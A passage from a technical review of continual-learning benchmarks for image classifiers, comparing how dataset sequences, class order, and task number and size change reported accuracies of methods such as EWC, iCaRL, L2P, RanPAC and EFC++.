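| Unrelated task | 71% | 57% | 29% | 28% | 70% |

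The plain network had once reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 training images. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 again with 400 images, it did no better than a network never trained on that dataset. It had therefore lost both its old accuracy and any head start on relearning.

The last row confirms that earlier datasets can interfere with new learning. After training on four other datasets, the plain network reached 57% on CIFAR-10, while a new network reached 71%. This gap appeared after far fewer tasks than the hundreds in Dohare and colleagues' permuted series.

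EWC's results closely match those of a network frozen after the first task, except when the background color changes. Both do well when the first task taught them good features that the last task also needs, and badly when the last task needs new ones. Veniat and colleagues let EWC choose its penalty strength after seeing whole series, which should have helped it. Choosing the strength on each task alone left almost no penalty, for the same reason that Pfülb and Gepperth's rules put EWC at a disadvantage. A final score on permuted MNIST can't show this weakness, because no earlier task returns with more data, and wide networks have room for every permutation.

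The method with reusable blocks is also limited, because it can replace only the upper blocks. When the background color changed and the network needed a new first layer, the method scored just two points higher than a new network. A simple baseline that freezes everything except the first layer reached 95%.

### From ten tasks to a hundred

Veniat and colleagues also ran many of the same methods on ten permuted MNIST tasks, ten Split CIFAR-100 tasks and their long series, in which each task has five classes from one dataset. Some tasks in the long series have thousands of training images and others only 25. The last third all have small training sets, so a network that can reuse old knowledge should have a growing advantage.

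| | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | CTrL, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 49% | 18% | 20% |
| Online EWC | 95% | 54% | 27% |
| HAT | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| Separate network for each task | 98% | 82% | 57% |
| Reusable blocks | 98% | 83% | 75% |

On the two standard tests, the method with reusable blocks shared nothing between tasks. Each task had plenty of data and differed enough from the others that training a separate network was the best choice, so neither test could show whether a method can transfer knowledge. On the long series, reusing blocks beat separate networks by 18 points with less than half the memory, but training took about seven times as much computation.

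Online EWC and HAT ended with similar scores for different reasons. Online EWC lost about 25 points through forgetting, so it must have learned the tasks to about 52% on average. HAT lost only about 10 points and had learned them to about 34%. A wider version of HAT forgot almost nothing but still reached only 32%. HAT had probably run out of free units, a problem that did not show up with only eight datasets.

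The datasets only partly explain the drop from 95% to 24%. The long series also has ten times as many tasks, most with far less data, and the permuted tasks used a fully connected network while the others used convolutional ones. Comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing one method across columns.

### The order of the datasets

Two of the short CTrL series also isolate the effect of task order. They contain the same six tasks, but the large and small CIFAR-10 tasks swap places. Online EWC's final accuracy over all six tasks was 54% with the large one first and 37% with the small one first. Separate networks scored 56% and 57%, so the tasks were about equally hard in both orders. EWC does better when the features it protects come from a large, varied dataset than when they come from 400 images. The method with reusable blocks depended less on order, scoring 67% with the large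 task first and 61% with the small one first.

*PatchAdaNet* (Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four orders of the five datasets in the class-incremental scenario. The method cuts each image into 16 patches. Small networks, trained on Tiny ImageNet and then frozen, extract simple features from each patch. Adapter layers combine these features and keep learning, with an EWC penalty and a second penalty that keeps their outputs close to a running average from earlier tasks. After each task, a linear classifier learns to label images from the resulting features. One version of the method uses convolutional layers, and another uses a Vision Transformer, which relates the patches to one another through attention.

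The table gives the range of average accuracy over the four dataset orders, and over five orders of the classes within Split CIFAR-10.

| | Orders of five datasets | Class orders within CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional version | 26.7–66.6% | 62.9–69.7% |
| Transformer version | 52.1–67.6% | 61.8–67.7% |

For the convolutional version, the order of the datasets changed the result by 40 points, while the order of the CIFAR-10 classes changed it by only 7. In one order, where SVHN followed MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed SVHN, the convolutional version ended at 8.3% and the transformer version at 46.2%. If each dataset counts equally, a network that classified the last dataset perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 20%, so the convolutional version either hadn't learned the last dataset well or confused it with the others. The two versions had their highest averages in different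 orders. In the order where the transformer version averaged 67.6%, the convolutional version averaged 58.3%.

Aouaidjia and colleagues conclude that the starting dataset and abrupt changes between consecutive datasets matter most. Four orders are too few to establish this, since changing the first dataset also changes which datasets are adjacent and which comes last. Korte and colleagues point out more generally that researchers can't cleanly vary task order and task similarity independently. Random variation between runs may also contribute. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional version ranged from 17.9% to 28.5% when only the random seed changed, though this 10.6-point range is much smaller than 40 points.

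Part of any order effect may also come from how researchers compute the average. These figures appear to average the accuracy after each of the five tasks, which gives a higher result when the easy datasets come first. Suppose a network never forgets and always scores what Serrà and colleagues' networks reached on each dataset alone. Its final accuracy would be 91.4% in any order, but its average over the five stages would be 95.5% from easiest to hardest and 86.8% from hardest to easiest.

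It is also not entirely clear what the PatchAdaNet scores measure. The method stores no old images while it learns features, but the paper doesn't specify which images the linear classifier trains on after each task. If these include images of old classes, the scores measure how useful the features still are, which is an easier test than requiring the whole system to learn without old data.

Serrà et al. and Ebrahimi et al. use random orders of the datasets, which prevents one lucky order from deciding a comparison. But an average over orders can hide a method that fails badly in some of them, so papers should also report each method's result on its worst order.

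### Real change over time

Joining unrelated datasets creates larger and more sudden changes than most deployed systems would encounter. Some researchers instead collect data in which the change is real. CORe50 shows everyday objects in different poses, as a robot might see them. CLEAR follows visual concepts over the years, so a network has to handle changes such as how a typical camera looks. CLOC contains many photographs in the order people took them, and the network has to predict where each one was taken.

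These suites avoid the artificial jump from digits to animals, but they give researchers less control. Veniat and colleagues consider CORe50 more realistic than MNIST variants, but say it doesn't allow a precise measurement of transfer. CLEAR divides its data by time period, while CLOC has no set tasks, so researchers using CLOC must decide when to test for forgetting. Bornschein and colleagues note that each of these suites follows one changing task, whereas NEVIS'22 covers many different ones. A network that does well on CLEAR could still fail when it has to learn something entirely new.

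### Weaknesses of dataset sequences

An image's style often reveals its dataset. Serrà and colleagues copied gray images into all three color channels and added a border of zeros to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A program could separate the gray datasets from color photographs by checking whether the three channels are equal, without recognizing anything in the image. This makes the task easier to identify than on Split MNIST, where a 4 and a 9 from different tasks look alike. A method that detects the dataset and switches to a matching module can score well without solving the harder problem of separating similar classes learned at different times. For this reason, *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also mixes classes from different datasets within each task.

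The labels can cause the opposite problem. If a network has 50 outputs for the five datasets, a handwritten 3 and a 3 on a house number count as different classes. A network that recognizes both as 3s but confuses their sources gets no credit, although for most purposes it would have learned something useful.

Many of these suites are also less varied than a reader might expect from the number of datasets. The five-dataset series has two datasets of digits, one of letters, one of clothing in the MNIST format, and only one, CIFAR-10, of photographs of objects and animals. Veniat and colleagues publish an example of the 100-task CTrL series in which 43 tasks use MNIST or SVHN digits. Two consecutive tasks contain the same five MNIST digits, so part of the benefit of reusing blocks comes from near repeats.

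Unequal dataset sizes affect both training and scoring. In Serrà and colleagues' series, SVHN has 73,257 training images and notMNIST has 16,853, so one pass over SVHN brings more than four times as many weight updates. The test sets differ even more, with 26,032 images for SVHN and 1,873 for notMNIST. If a researcher pooled the test images of the five datasets, 45% would come from SVHN. A network that scored 94% on SVHN and zero on the rest would then score 42% overall, compared with 19% if each dataset counted equally. Equal weights are fairer, but a ten-point drop on an easy dataset still counts the same as one on a hard dataset. The forgetting ratio corrects for this by comparing accuracy on each dataset with that dataset's own ceiling and floor.

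Datasets with the same name can contain different data. Pfülb and Gepperth's version of notMNIST had about 31 times as many training images as Serrà and colleagues' version, so results on "the five datasets" from different papers may not be comparable.

The most serious limitation is that many experiments, including those of Serrà and colleagues, Ebrahimi and colleagues, and Veniat and colleagues, give the model the task's identity at test time. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) notes that competitive modular methods on CTrL depend on this information. When the task is known, the baseline is a separate network trained from scratch for each dataset. Online EWC and replay both reduced forgetting compared with a plain network, but on the short CTrL series they averaged 43% and 44% accuracy, compared with 58% for separate networks.

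## How much do results change with which classes are grouped together and in what order?

Final accuracy can change by 20 points or more when a network learns the same classes in a different class sequence, though on full-size benchmarks the change is often only a few points. A class sequence combines a class split, which determines the classes in each task, with an order for the tasks. For $N$ classes in $K$ tasks of equal size, the number of possible sequences is

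$$\frac{N!}{\left((N/K)!\right)^K}$$

Six classes can be ordered in 720 ways. The order within a task doesn't matter, because the network trains on all of a task's classes together, so three tasks of two classes have 720 / 8 = 90 possible sequences. These are made up of 15 class splits with six task orders each. Split MNIST has 113,400 possible sequences, including the usual one that runs from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9. With 100 classes in ten tasks, there are more than $10^{92}$. Most papers run three to five sequences and report the mean and standard deviation.

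### All 90 sequences of six classes

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, used only the first six classes of CIFAR-100 so that they could run every sequence. They trained each of eleven methods on all 90 sequences and tested it on all six classes without telling it which task each image came from. They then compared the full range of results with the range from three random seeds (0, 42 and 1993) that papers in this field commonly use to choose sequences.

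The table gives the lowest and highest final accuracy for five of the methods. EWC, DER and iCaRL start from random weights. DER (unrelated to DER++) expands the network for each new task, and iCaRL stores old images. L2P and RanPAC use a frozen pretrained network. L2P learns a small set of extra inputs for it, while RanPAC passes the network's features through a fixed random layer and compares the result with an average for each class. EDGE is Lai and colleagues' method for choosing three sequences.

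| | All 90 sequences | Three usual seeds | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.5–39.0% | 26.2–27.5% | 12.5–28.2% |
| DER | 16.8–45.5% | 24.2–34.2% | 26.4–41.3% |
| iCaRL | 36.3–53.3% | 43.0–43.0% | 38.5–43.3% |
| L2P | 71.8–92.5% | 83.8–87.3% | 72.8–92.0% |
| RanPAC | 98.5–98.8% | 98.7–98.8% | 98.7–98.8% |

The class sequence can change EWC's accuracy by 26.5 points, but the three seeds show very little of this variation. They are also misleading about which method has the lower worst-case accuracy, because DER's lowest accuracy is below EWC's on the three seeds but above it over all 90 sequences.

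EWC's three results were unusually close together, though. If the 90 accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, their range implies a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, and the best and worst of three random sequences would typically differ by about 9 points. Only about 2% of random triples would span 1.3 points or less, so results from three seeds are usually less misleading than they were here.

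Much of EWC's range could also come from how well the network learned its last task, rather than from how much it forgot. A network that learned the last two classes perfectly and forgot the other four would score 33%. EWC scores less than six points above that on its best sequence, and on its worst it scores below the 17% expected from guessing.

Networks that start from random weights also had very little data in this experiment, only 1,000 training images per task. Lai and colleagues also ran the methods on all 100 classes, where DER scored between 56% and 60% on EDGE's three sequences, well above its best result on six classes, although choosing among 100 classes should be much harder. With 100 classes, EWC's range on EDGE's sequences was only 3.4 points, and L2P's was 3.0. The large ranges in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary Split CIFAR-100 results. But results on a full-size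 benchmark can still vary a lot. On photographs of 200 bird species, L2P ranged from 59.8% to 76.0% on EDGE's sequences, while the three usual seeds gave a range of only 2.4 points.

RanPAC's range on the six CIFAR-100 classes amounts to two of the 600 test images. This makes sense because the average of a class's features doesn't depend on when the class arrived. RanPAC was less stable on six classes from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where it ranged from 90.9% to 96.3%. CODA-Prompt, a method similar to L2P, ranged from 18.7% to 57.8% on the same classes.

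### How EDGE chooses its sequences

EDGE looks for an easy and a hard sequence without training any network, using only the names of the classes. The text encoder of CLIP turns each name into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the classes are. A sequence with tasks $C_1,\dots,C_K$ then gets the score

$$S=\frac{K}{(K-1)N}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\;\sum_{c\in C_i}\;\sum_{c'\in C_{i+1}}\text{Sim}(c,c')$$

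which adds up the similarities between classes in neighboring tasks. To build the hard sequence, EDGE puts similar classes in the same task, so that apples and pears arrive together, and then orders the tasks so that each is as unlike the earlier ones as possible. It tries this with finer and coarser groupings and keeps the sequence with the lowest score. For the easy sequence, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and looks for the highest score. The third sequence is random. The search takes about half a second for 100 classes.

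For L2P, EDGE came within about a percentage point of both ends of the true accuracy range. For EWC, it found the worst accuracy exactly but missed the best by 11 points. For DER, the lowest of its three results was 26.4%, almost ten points above the true minimum and higher than the worst result from the three usual seeds. EDGE searches the same way for every method, so it can't find a sequence that is hard for only one of them.

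The best evidence for EDGE comes from the bird photographs, where Lai and colleagues compared it with hundreds of random sequences. L2P scored 58.5% on EDGE's hard sequence and 72.3% on its easy one. Of 600 random sequences, six gave lower accuracy than the hard one and none gave higher accuracy than the easy one. EASE, another method for pretrained networks, had a much narrower range of accuracy. Of more than 400 random sequences tested with it, four fell below EDGE's range and one fell above it. Finding such extremes by chance would take many training runs.

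EDGE saves much less work when the aim is to describe the whole distribution. In the six-class experiments, five or six random sequences described it about as well as three EDGE sequences, and the two approaches gave similar results after ten to twenty sequences.

Lai and colleagues also summarize EDGE's three results as a mean and standard deviation, which is questionable. Suppose EDGE finds the true best and worst of 90 accuracies that follow a bell curve, and the random sequence falls in the middle. The standard deviation of the three results will then be about twice the true one. Reporting the easy, hard and random results separately would be clearer.

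Class names can also be a poor guide to what images look like. On natural images, grouping classes by image similarity instead of name similarity would leave about 80% of them in the same task. The two measures agreed less well on medical images, with rank correlations of 0.59 for stages of diabetic eye disease and 0.28 for types of skin lesion. When Lai and colleagues had a language model write a short visual description of each class, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.65.

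### How many random sequences are enough?

Lai and colleagues argue that random sampling is impractical because the number of sequences is so large. They derive a bound on the number of random sequences, $L$, needed to estimate mean accuracy to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. When the total number of sequences $|\Omega|$ is much larger than $L$, it is approximately

$$L\ge\frac{\ln(2|\Omega|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

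For 100 classes, an error of at most 0.1 (ten percentage points) and 95% confidence, they put this at about 20,000 sequences. That figure comes from an approximation that ignores how classes are grouped into tasks. With the correct count for ten tasks, their formula gives about 10,800.

Either number is far too high. The proof makes the chance of a large error small enough to cover $|\Omega|$ separate estimates at once, but there is only one mean to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random draws, gives

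$$L\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 40}{0.02}\approx 185$$

The total number of sequences doesn't appear in this formula. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

Even 185 sequences is an overestimate, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that accuracies lie between 0 and 100%. If the standard deviation is 5.4 points, as estimated for EWC on six classes, the mean of three random sequences has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so it would almost always be within ten points of the true mean. Getting within one point with 95% confidence would take about 110 sequences, but only four if the standard deviation were one point.

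In their second theorem, they state that adding two known extreme sequences greatly reduces the number of random ones needed. If the extremes are ten points apart, they need about 50 for the same error of ten points. But any single sequence would then already be within ten points of the mean, because all accuracies lie between the extremes. The improvement comes from knowing that the range is narrow, which would help random sampling just as much. Adding both extremes to the average can also bias it, because the best sequence may be closer to the mean than the worst is.

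The paper also describes the mean from random sequences as biased. The mean from any one set of three can be too high or too low, but random draws don't favor either direction, so these errors cancel out over many sets.

Three draws give a much worse estimate of the spread. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. Lai and colleagues also divide the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two, which makes the estimated variance a third too low on average. Part of the underestimate they criticize therefore comes from their formula, which researchers can correct without running more sequences.

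Three draws will also usually miss rare bad sequences, which is the strongest argument for EDGE. The chance that at least one draw comes from the worst 5% is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 random sequences, however many sequences there are in total.

A standard deviation may also not show that bad sequences fall further from the mean than good ones. Lai and colleagues describe the accuracies as close to a bell curve, but they tested this only after transforming the data to fit one better. For L2P on CIFAR-100, the transformation raised accuracy to roughly the twelfth power, which suggests a long tail of low accuracies.

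A few sequences may be enough to compare the average accuracy of two methods if both run on the same ones, since a sequence that is hard for one method is often hard for the other. A claim about stability needs more. Lai and colleagues ranked six methods for pretrained networks by worst case, best case and stability on two datasets. The rankings from the three seeds differed from those based on all 90 sequences by a total of 22 places, while the rankings from EDGE differed by 8. Most of the errors with the three seeds were in the stability rankings.

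### What makes a sequence hard?

Final performance is highly sensitive to the order in which classes arrive, according to Lai and colleagues, who cite Bell and Lawrence's *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) among other papers. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues had already tried to find out which properties of a sequence make it hard.

The study used Task2Vec to measure task difficulty independently of the continual learning method. Task2Vec represents each task as a vector by training a new output layer on a pretrained network, then calculating the Fisher information of the network's filters, which EWC also uses to measure importance. On a hard task, the network's predictions are uncertain for many images, which makes these values larger. The distance between a task's vector and that of a trivial task therefore estimates the task's difficulty, and the distance between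 two tasks' vectors estimates how different the tasks are.

Nguyen and colleagues made a two-class task from each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and drew 120 random series of five tasks. The networks had a separate head for each task. The total difficulty of the five tasks correlated at 0.86 with the final error of synaptic intelligence and at 0.69 with that of VCL. On MNIST, the correlations were much weaker, at 0.24 and 0.05 with the largest network. They were somewhat stronger with smaller networks, for which the digits were harder to classify.

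They then ran a fixed set of five tasks in all 120 possible orders, which kept total difficulty constant and changed only which tasks were neighbors. Error did not rise with the total difference between consecutive tasks, as it should if dissimilar neighbors cause more forgetting. Of eleven combinations of method, network and dataset, four showed a weak negative correlation, between −0.20 and −0.26, and the other seven showed no clear correlation. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in error.

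In one of their examples, synaptic intelligence forgot little in either of two task orders but learned the later tasks less well in one of the orders. They suggest that a fixed penalty strength may have made the network too rigid. With VCL, learning a new task sometimes harmed the task just before it but helped an earlier one, so measuring only the difference between neighboring tasks may miss much of what matters.

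These results seem to conflict with EDGE, which treats a sequence as harder when neighboring tasks are less similar. Lai and colleagues reason that the weights have to change more when the next task is very different. Farquhar and Gal's argument about confident mistakes suggests instead that similar tasks are harder, since a network that has learned apples is more likely to mistake a pear for an apple than to mistake a bus for one.

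The conflict may come from what each study varied. EDGE changes the class split as well as the order. Putting apples and pears in the same task makes the tasks less alike, but it also makes that task harder. These effects always occur together because the total similarity among a fixed set of classes is constant, as Lai and colleagues note in their proof. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty of the tasks matters more than which of them are adjacent. This can't be the full explanation, since their networks only had to separate the two classes within each task, while a class-incremental network must eventually separate every class from every other. The 90 runs on six classes could help settle the question. They include six orders of each class split, so comparing orders within a split would show the effect of order alone.

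The choice of digit pairs can also affect how methods compare on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues made an easy series, starting with 0 against 1 and then 1 against 8, and a hard one that includes 2 against 5 and 3 against 5. Synaptic intelligence and VCL with stored examples had about the same error on the usual Split MNIST pairs, but synaptic intelligence was slightly better on both the easy and hard series.

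### Mixing classes from five datasets

In most class-incremental benchmarks, all classes come from one dataset, so regrouping them has a limited effect on how varied a task can be. Li and colleagues made a much larger change with CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST. In one version, each task was a whole dataset. In the other, they pooled all the classes and shuffled them across tasks, so one task might contain handwritten 7s, dogs and airplanes. In both versions, the network had to choose among all the classes at the end.

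The table shows final accuracy for nine of the 20 methods. InfLoRA, DualPrompt and L2P train small additions to a pretrained network. MoE-Adapter4CL also adds small modules, called experts, and learns which to use for each input. ER-ACE and iCaRL store old images.

| | One dataset per task | Classes mixed across tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.1% | 58.0% | −29.1 |
| InfLoRA | 83.7% | 57.1% | −26.5 |
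| DualPrompt | 73.5% | 52.8% | −20.7 |
| L2P | 64.7% | 47.6% | −17.1 |
| ER-ACE | 85.9% | 82.7% | −3.2 |
| iCaRL | 81.2% | 81.8% | +0.6 |
| EWC | 26.2% | 28.7% | +2.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 39.8% | 54.9% | +15.1 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9% | 76.8% | +23.8 |

(The paper's text gives EWC's gain as 3.9 points, but the accuracies in its results table differ by only 2.5.)

The ranking of the 20 methods changed greatly. RanPAC fell from second to eleventh, and iCaRL rose from eighth to second. The results also depend on how accuracy is measured. When the classes were mixed, OCM, another replay method, lost 2.3 points of final accuracy but gained 9.3 points in average accuracy over all stages of training.

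Li and colleagues' explanation is that many methods rely on the classes in a task having something in common. L2P and DualPrompt, for example, learn inputs that suit a task as a whole, which is difficult when the task contains both digits and dogs. They suggest that RanPAC's single random layer can't separate such different classes well. MoE-Adapter4CL can instead send digits to one expert and animals to another. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment in the paper isolates the mechanisms.

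A simpler possibility is that mixing puts similar classes in different tasks. When each task is a whole dataset, a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 are in the same task, so the network learns to tell them apart directly, and classes from different tasks are easy to distinguish by image style. After mixing, the 4 may be in the first task and the 9 in the fourth, so the network may never train on the two together. Stored images would bring them together again, which could explain why ER-ACE and iCaRL changed so little, but not why WA, which also stores images, lost 12 points. To test this, one could mix datasets within each task but keep similar-looking classes together. If Li and colleagues are right, accuracy should still fall for L2P and RanPAC, but if separating similar classes is the problem, it should mostly recover.

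Neither explanation fits RanPAC well. Its random layer is the same in both versions and has to separate the same classes by the end. If the layer couldn't distinguish digits from dogs, RanPAC should also have failed with one dataset per task. A method that only compares fixed features with class averages should give almost the same results however the classes are grouped, as RanPAC did in Lai and colleagues' experiment with six CIFAR-100 classes. So the 29-point drop suggests that some part of the system that adapts to the tasks went wrong, or that the two versions differed in another way. Running RanPAC with every trainable part switched off would be a simple first check.

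Scoring could account for some of the drop. With one dataset per task, each dataset counts equally, but with mixed tasks SVHN may count for more because it has so many test images. Even if RanPAC made all its errors on SVHN, any extra weight could lower its score by only about 16 points.

The standard deviation of RanPAC's results across runs also rose, from 0.07 points with one dataset per task to 4.2 points with mixed classes. Its stability on six classes from CIFAR-100 therefore did not guarantee stability when tasks combined several datasets. Lai and colleagues tested every possible sequence of those six classes, but all six came from the same kind of image.

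The results on the mixed datasets also conflict with EDGE's rule that a sequence is easier when its tasks are more alike. Spreading each dataset's classes over several tasks makes the tasks more alike, but it lowered the final accuracy of 15 of the 20 methods. Putting similar classes in different tasks raised L2P's score by 14 points on the bird photographs but lowered it by 17 points on the mixed datasets. Class names would be an especially misleading guide to similarity on the mixed datasets, because the digits in MNIST and SVHN have the same names but look very different.

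Which arrangement is more realistic depends on the application. Li and colleagues give the example of a home robot that has to learn a new plant and new shoes on the same day. A shop that adds a range of shoes at once would give its system a task full of similar classes, closer to EDGE's hard sequence. A method intended for general use should handle both arrangements.

### Class order and random seed

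A random seed often controls the network's starting weights as well as the class sequence, so a standard deviation over seeds may combine two sources of variation. Aouaidjia and colleagues separated them by testing PatchAdaNet with up to 15 seeds and one fixed class order, then with five random class orders and one fixed seed. The table gives the range of average accuracy in the class-incremental scenario.

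| | 15 seeds, one class order | Five class orders, one seed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional version | 64.8–67.0% | 62.9–69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer version | 63.8–65.1% | 61.8–67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional version | 17.9–28.5% | 28.8–31.9% |
| CIFAR-100, transformer version | 29.3–32.9% | 33.9–36.6% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the class order had a larger effect than changing the seed, even though there were only a third as many runs. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional version varied more with the seed than with the class order. Aouaidjia and colleagues conclude that accuracy on both datasets doesn't depend on the specific class order, because the five orders gave similar results.

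The CIFAR-100 results suggest otherwise. For both versions, all five random orders gave higher accuracy than any of the 15 runs with the fixed order. The convolutional version averaged 22.3% with the fixed order and 30.5% with the random ones, a gap of about 8 points, while the random orders differed from each other by only about 3 points. The fixed order may simply be a hard one, in which case the paper's main comparison, which uses it, understates how well PatchAdaNet does on a typical order. The two sets of runs could also have differed in some other respect.

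Testing only a few orders can also miss an occasional failure. On miniImageNet, the convolutional version scored between 20.9% and 24.4% in four of the five orders and 14.2% in the other. Three of those five orders, chosen at random, would have a 40% chance of not including the bad one.

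## How much do results change with the number and size of tasks?

The ranking of two methods on the same dataset can reverse when a researcher changes only how many classes are added at a time. This number often differs between papers. When Li and colleagues reran published methods under the settings of the original papers, they needed seven different ways of dividing 100 classes into tasks. Five used equal tasks of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes. The other two put 50 classes in the first task and then added 5 or 10 at a time.

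### From two classes per task to fifty

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) proposed a test for class-incremental learning in *iCaRL*, when there was no agreed one. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 in batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes and tested them after each batch on all the classes so far. The mean of these accuracies is called the average incremental accuracy. Their method, iCaRL, stores up to 2,000 old images and assigns a new image to the class whose stored images have average features closest to its own. It also uses distillation, which trains the network to keep giving its old responses.

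The table shows average incremental accuracy for iCaRL, for two versions that each lack one of its parts, and for learning without forgetting, which uses distillation but stores no images.

| Classes per task | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 57.0% | 61.2% | 64.1% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| iCaRL, classifying by the network's outputs | 36.6% | 50.9% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 68.2% |
| iCaRL without distillation | 57.6% | 57.9% | 59.9% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
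| Learning without forgetting | 11.7% | 32.6% | 44.4% | 54.4% | 64.5% |

iCaRL leads learning without forgetting by 45 points with two classes per task and by only 4 with 50. The value of its parts changes too. Comparing features instead of using the network's outputs gains 20 points with two classes per task and almost nothing with 50. Distillation gains about 3 points with 50 classes per task but makes no useful difference with two.

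Part of the narrowing comes from averaging the test scores. With 50 classes per task there are only two tests, and the first follows ordinary training on 50 classes, so half of the average does not measure continual learning. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (2018), which uses the same five task sizes, leaves the first test out of the average for this reason.

Final accuracy also depends on the number of tasks. A network that gets its last task entirely right and everything else wrong scores 10% with ten equally sized tasks and 20% with five. In Li and colleagues' runs, EWC ended at 11.0% with ten tasks and 20.6% with five. Both scores are roughly what a network would get if it remembered only its last task, so the higher score with five larger tasks does not mean that EWC forgot less.

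The effect of the number and size of tasks also depends on the method. The replay method OCM ended at 43.9% accuracy with ten tasks and 42.8% with fifty, but the accuracy of some prompt methods for pretrained networks collapses when each task has only one class.

Methods that store no images are usually more sensitive to the number of tasks. *Divide and not forget* (Rypeść, Cygert and colleagues, 2024) compared several of them on CIFAR-100, split into 10, 20 and 50 equal tasks. With ten tasks, EWC averaged 37.8% and a plain network 26.4%. With fifty, they averaged 9.2% and 9.4%. Learning without forgetting averaged 47.0% with ten tasks, and FeTrIL, which freezes its features after the first task, averaged 46.3%. With fifty, Learning without forgetting fell to 18.9% and FeTrIL to 27.0%, even though FeTrIL's frozen features came from only two classes. A network that keeps training its features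 can improve them, but each of the 49 later tasks can also damage what it learned before.

### More tasks or smaller tasks?

Accuracy usually falls when researchers divide a dataset into more tasks. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) divides the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into 5, 10 or 20 tasks, and every method it compares does worse as the number rises. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, going from 10 to 20 tasks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet lowers accuracy much more than it lowers the upper bound, so most of the drop comes from learning the tasks in sequence.

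These comparisons can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of their size, because dividing a fixed set of classes into more tasks leaves fewer classes in each. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) keeps the number of tasks at six and varies the amount of data in each. On Split CIFAR-100 and permuted MNIST, with one pass over the data, forgetting in a fully connected network rises sharply with the amount of data per task and then levels off. More data means more updates that can move the weights away from earlier solutions. The network has probably also learned more, so it has more to forget, as with Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's extra passes over rotated digits.

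Smaller tasks should therefore each do less damage. But accuracy still falls when researchers split a dataset into more tasks, which suggests that the extra task changes and the smaller number of classes the network trains on together outweigh this benefit.

### A large first task

Researchers who study methods that store no images often put 40% or 50% of the classes in the first task. *EFC++* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods with and without this large first task. They trained every network from random weights, used five seeds with different class orders, and gave all methods the same training on the first task.

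The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100. FeCAM freezes its features after the first task, then describes each class by the average and spread of its features. SSRE keeps training but strongly discourages changes to the features. R-DFCIL generates synthetic images of old classes. EFC++, Magistri and colleagues' own method, discourages feature changes mainly in directions that affect the old classes' outputs.

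| | 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 | 40 classes, then twenty tasks of 3 | Ten tasks of 10 | Twenty tasks of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 21.1% | 13.5% | 31.2% | 17.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 20.7% | 11.8% | 32.8% | 17.4% |
| SSRE | 57.5% | 53.0% | 30.4% | 17.5% |
| FeCAM | 62.1% | 58.7% | 37.6% | 23.8% |
| R-DFCIL | 52.2% | 41.0% | 42.1% | 30.4% |
| EFC++ | 62.2% | 57.6% | 47.5% | 33.7% |

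FeCAM beats R-DFCIL by 10 points with a 50-class first task but loses to it by more than 4 with ten equal tasks. Between the same two settings, SSRE goes from 36 points ahead of EWC to slightly behind it. FeCAM and EFC++ are tied in the first column and 10 points apart in the third, so a researcher who tested only with a large first task would have seen no reason to keep training the features.

A large first task favors freezing partly because it produces better features. Magistri and colleagues trained networks on the first 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100, froze them, and measured how well a new output layer could separate all 100 classes. They compared the result with joint training. The gap between the two, which is the most that further training of the features could gain, was much larger after 10 classes than after 50.

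The other reason is in the scoring. They weight each task by its number of classes:

$$A_{\text{final}}=\frac{\sum_i |C_i|\,a_i}{\sum_i |C_i|}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of classes in task $i$ and $a_i$ is the accuracy on that task at the end. A 50-class first task then makes up half of the final score. It counts for even more in average incremental accuracy, because the early tests contain little else. Over the eleven tests, the first 50 classes carry about 70% of the total weight. With ten equal tasks, the first task carries about 29%.

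Suppose a network learns its first task to 80% accuracy and then stops learning. With the 50-class start, its final accuracy would be 40% and its average incremental accuracy about 56%. Both are well above the 21% and 41% that Magistri and colleagues measured for EWC in that setting. With ten equal tasks, the same network would score 8% and 23%, compared with 31% and 49% for EWC.

The columns in the table differ in the first task, but the later tasks are also smaller in the first column than in the third. In a more controlled comparison, Magistri and colleagues trained EFC++ on the same ten steps of five classes, once after learning 50 other classes and once from random weights. The average features of each class drifted further when the network started from random weights. This supports their view that a large first task reduces the need to change the features later.

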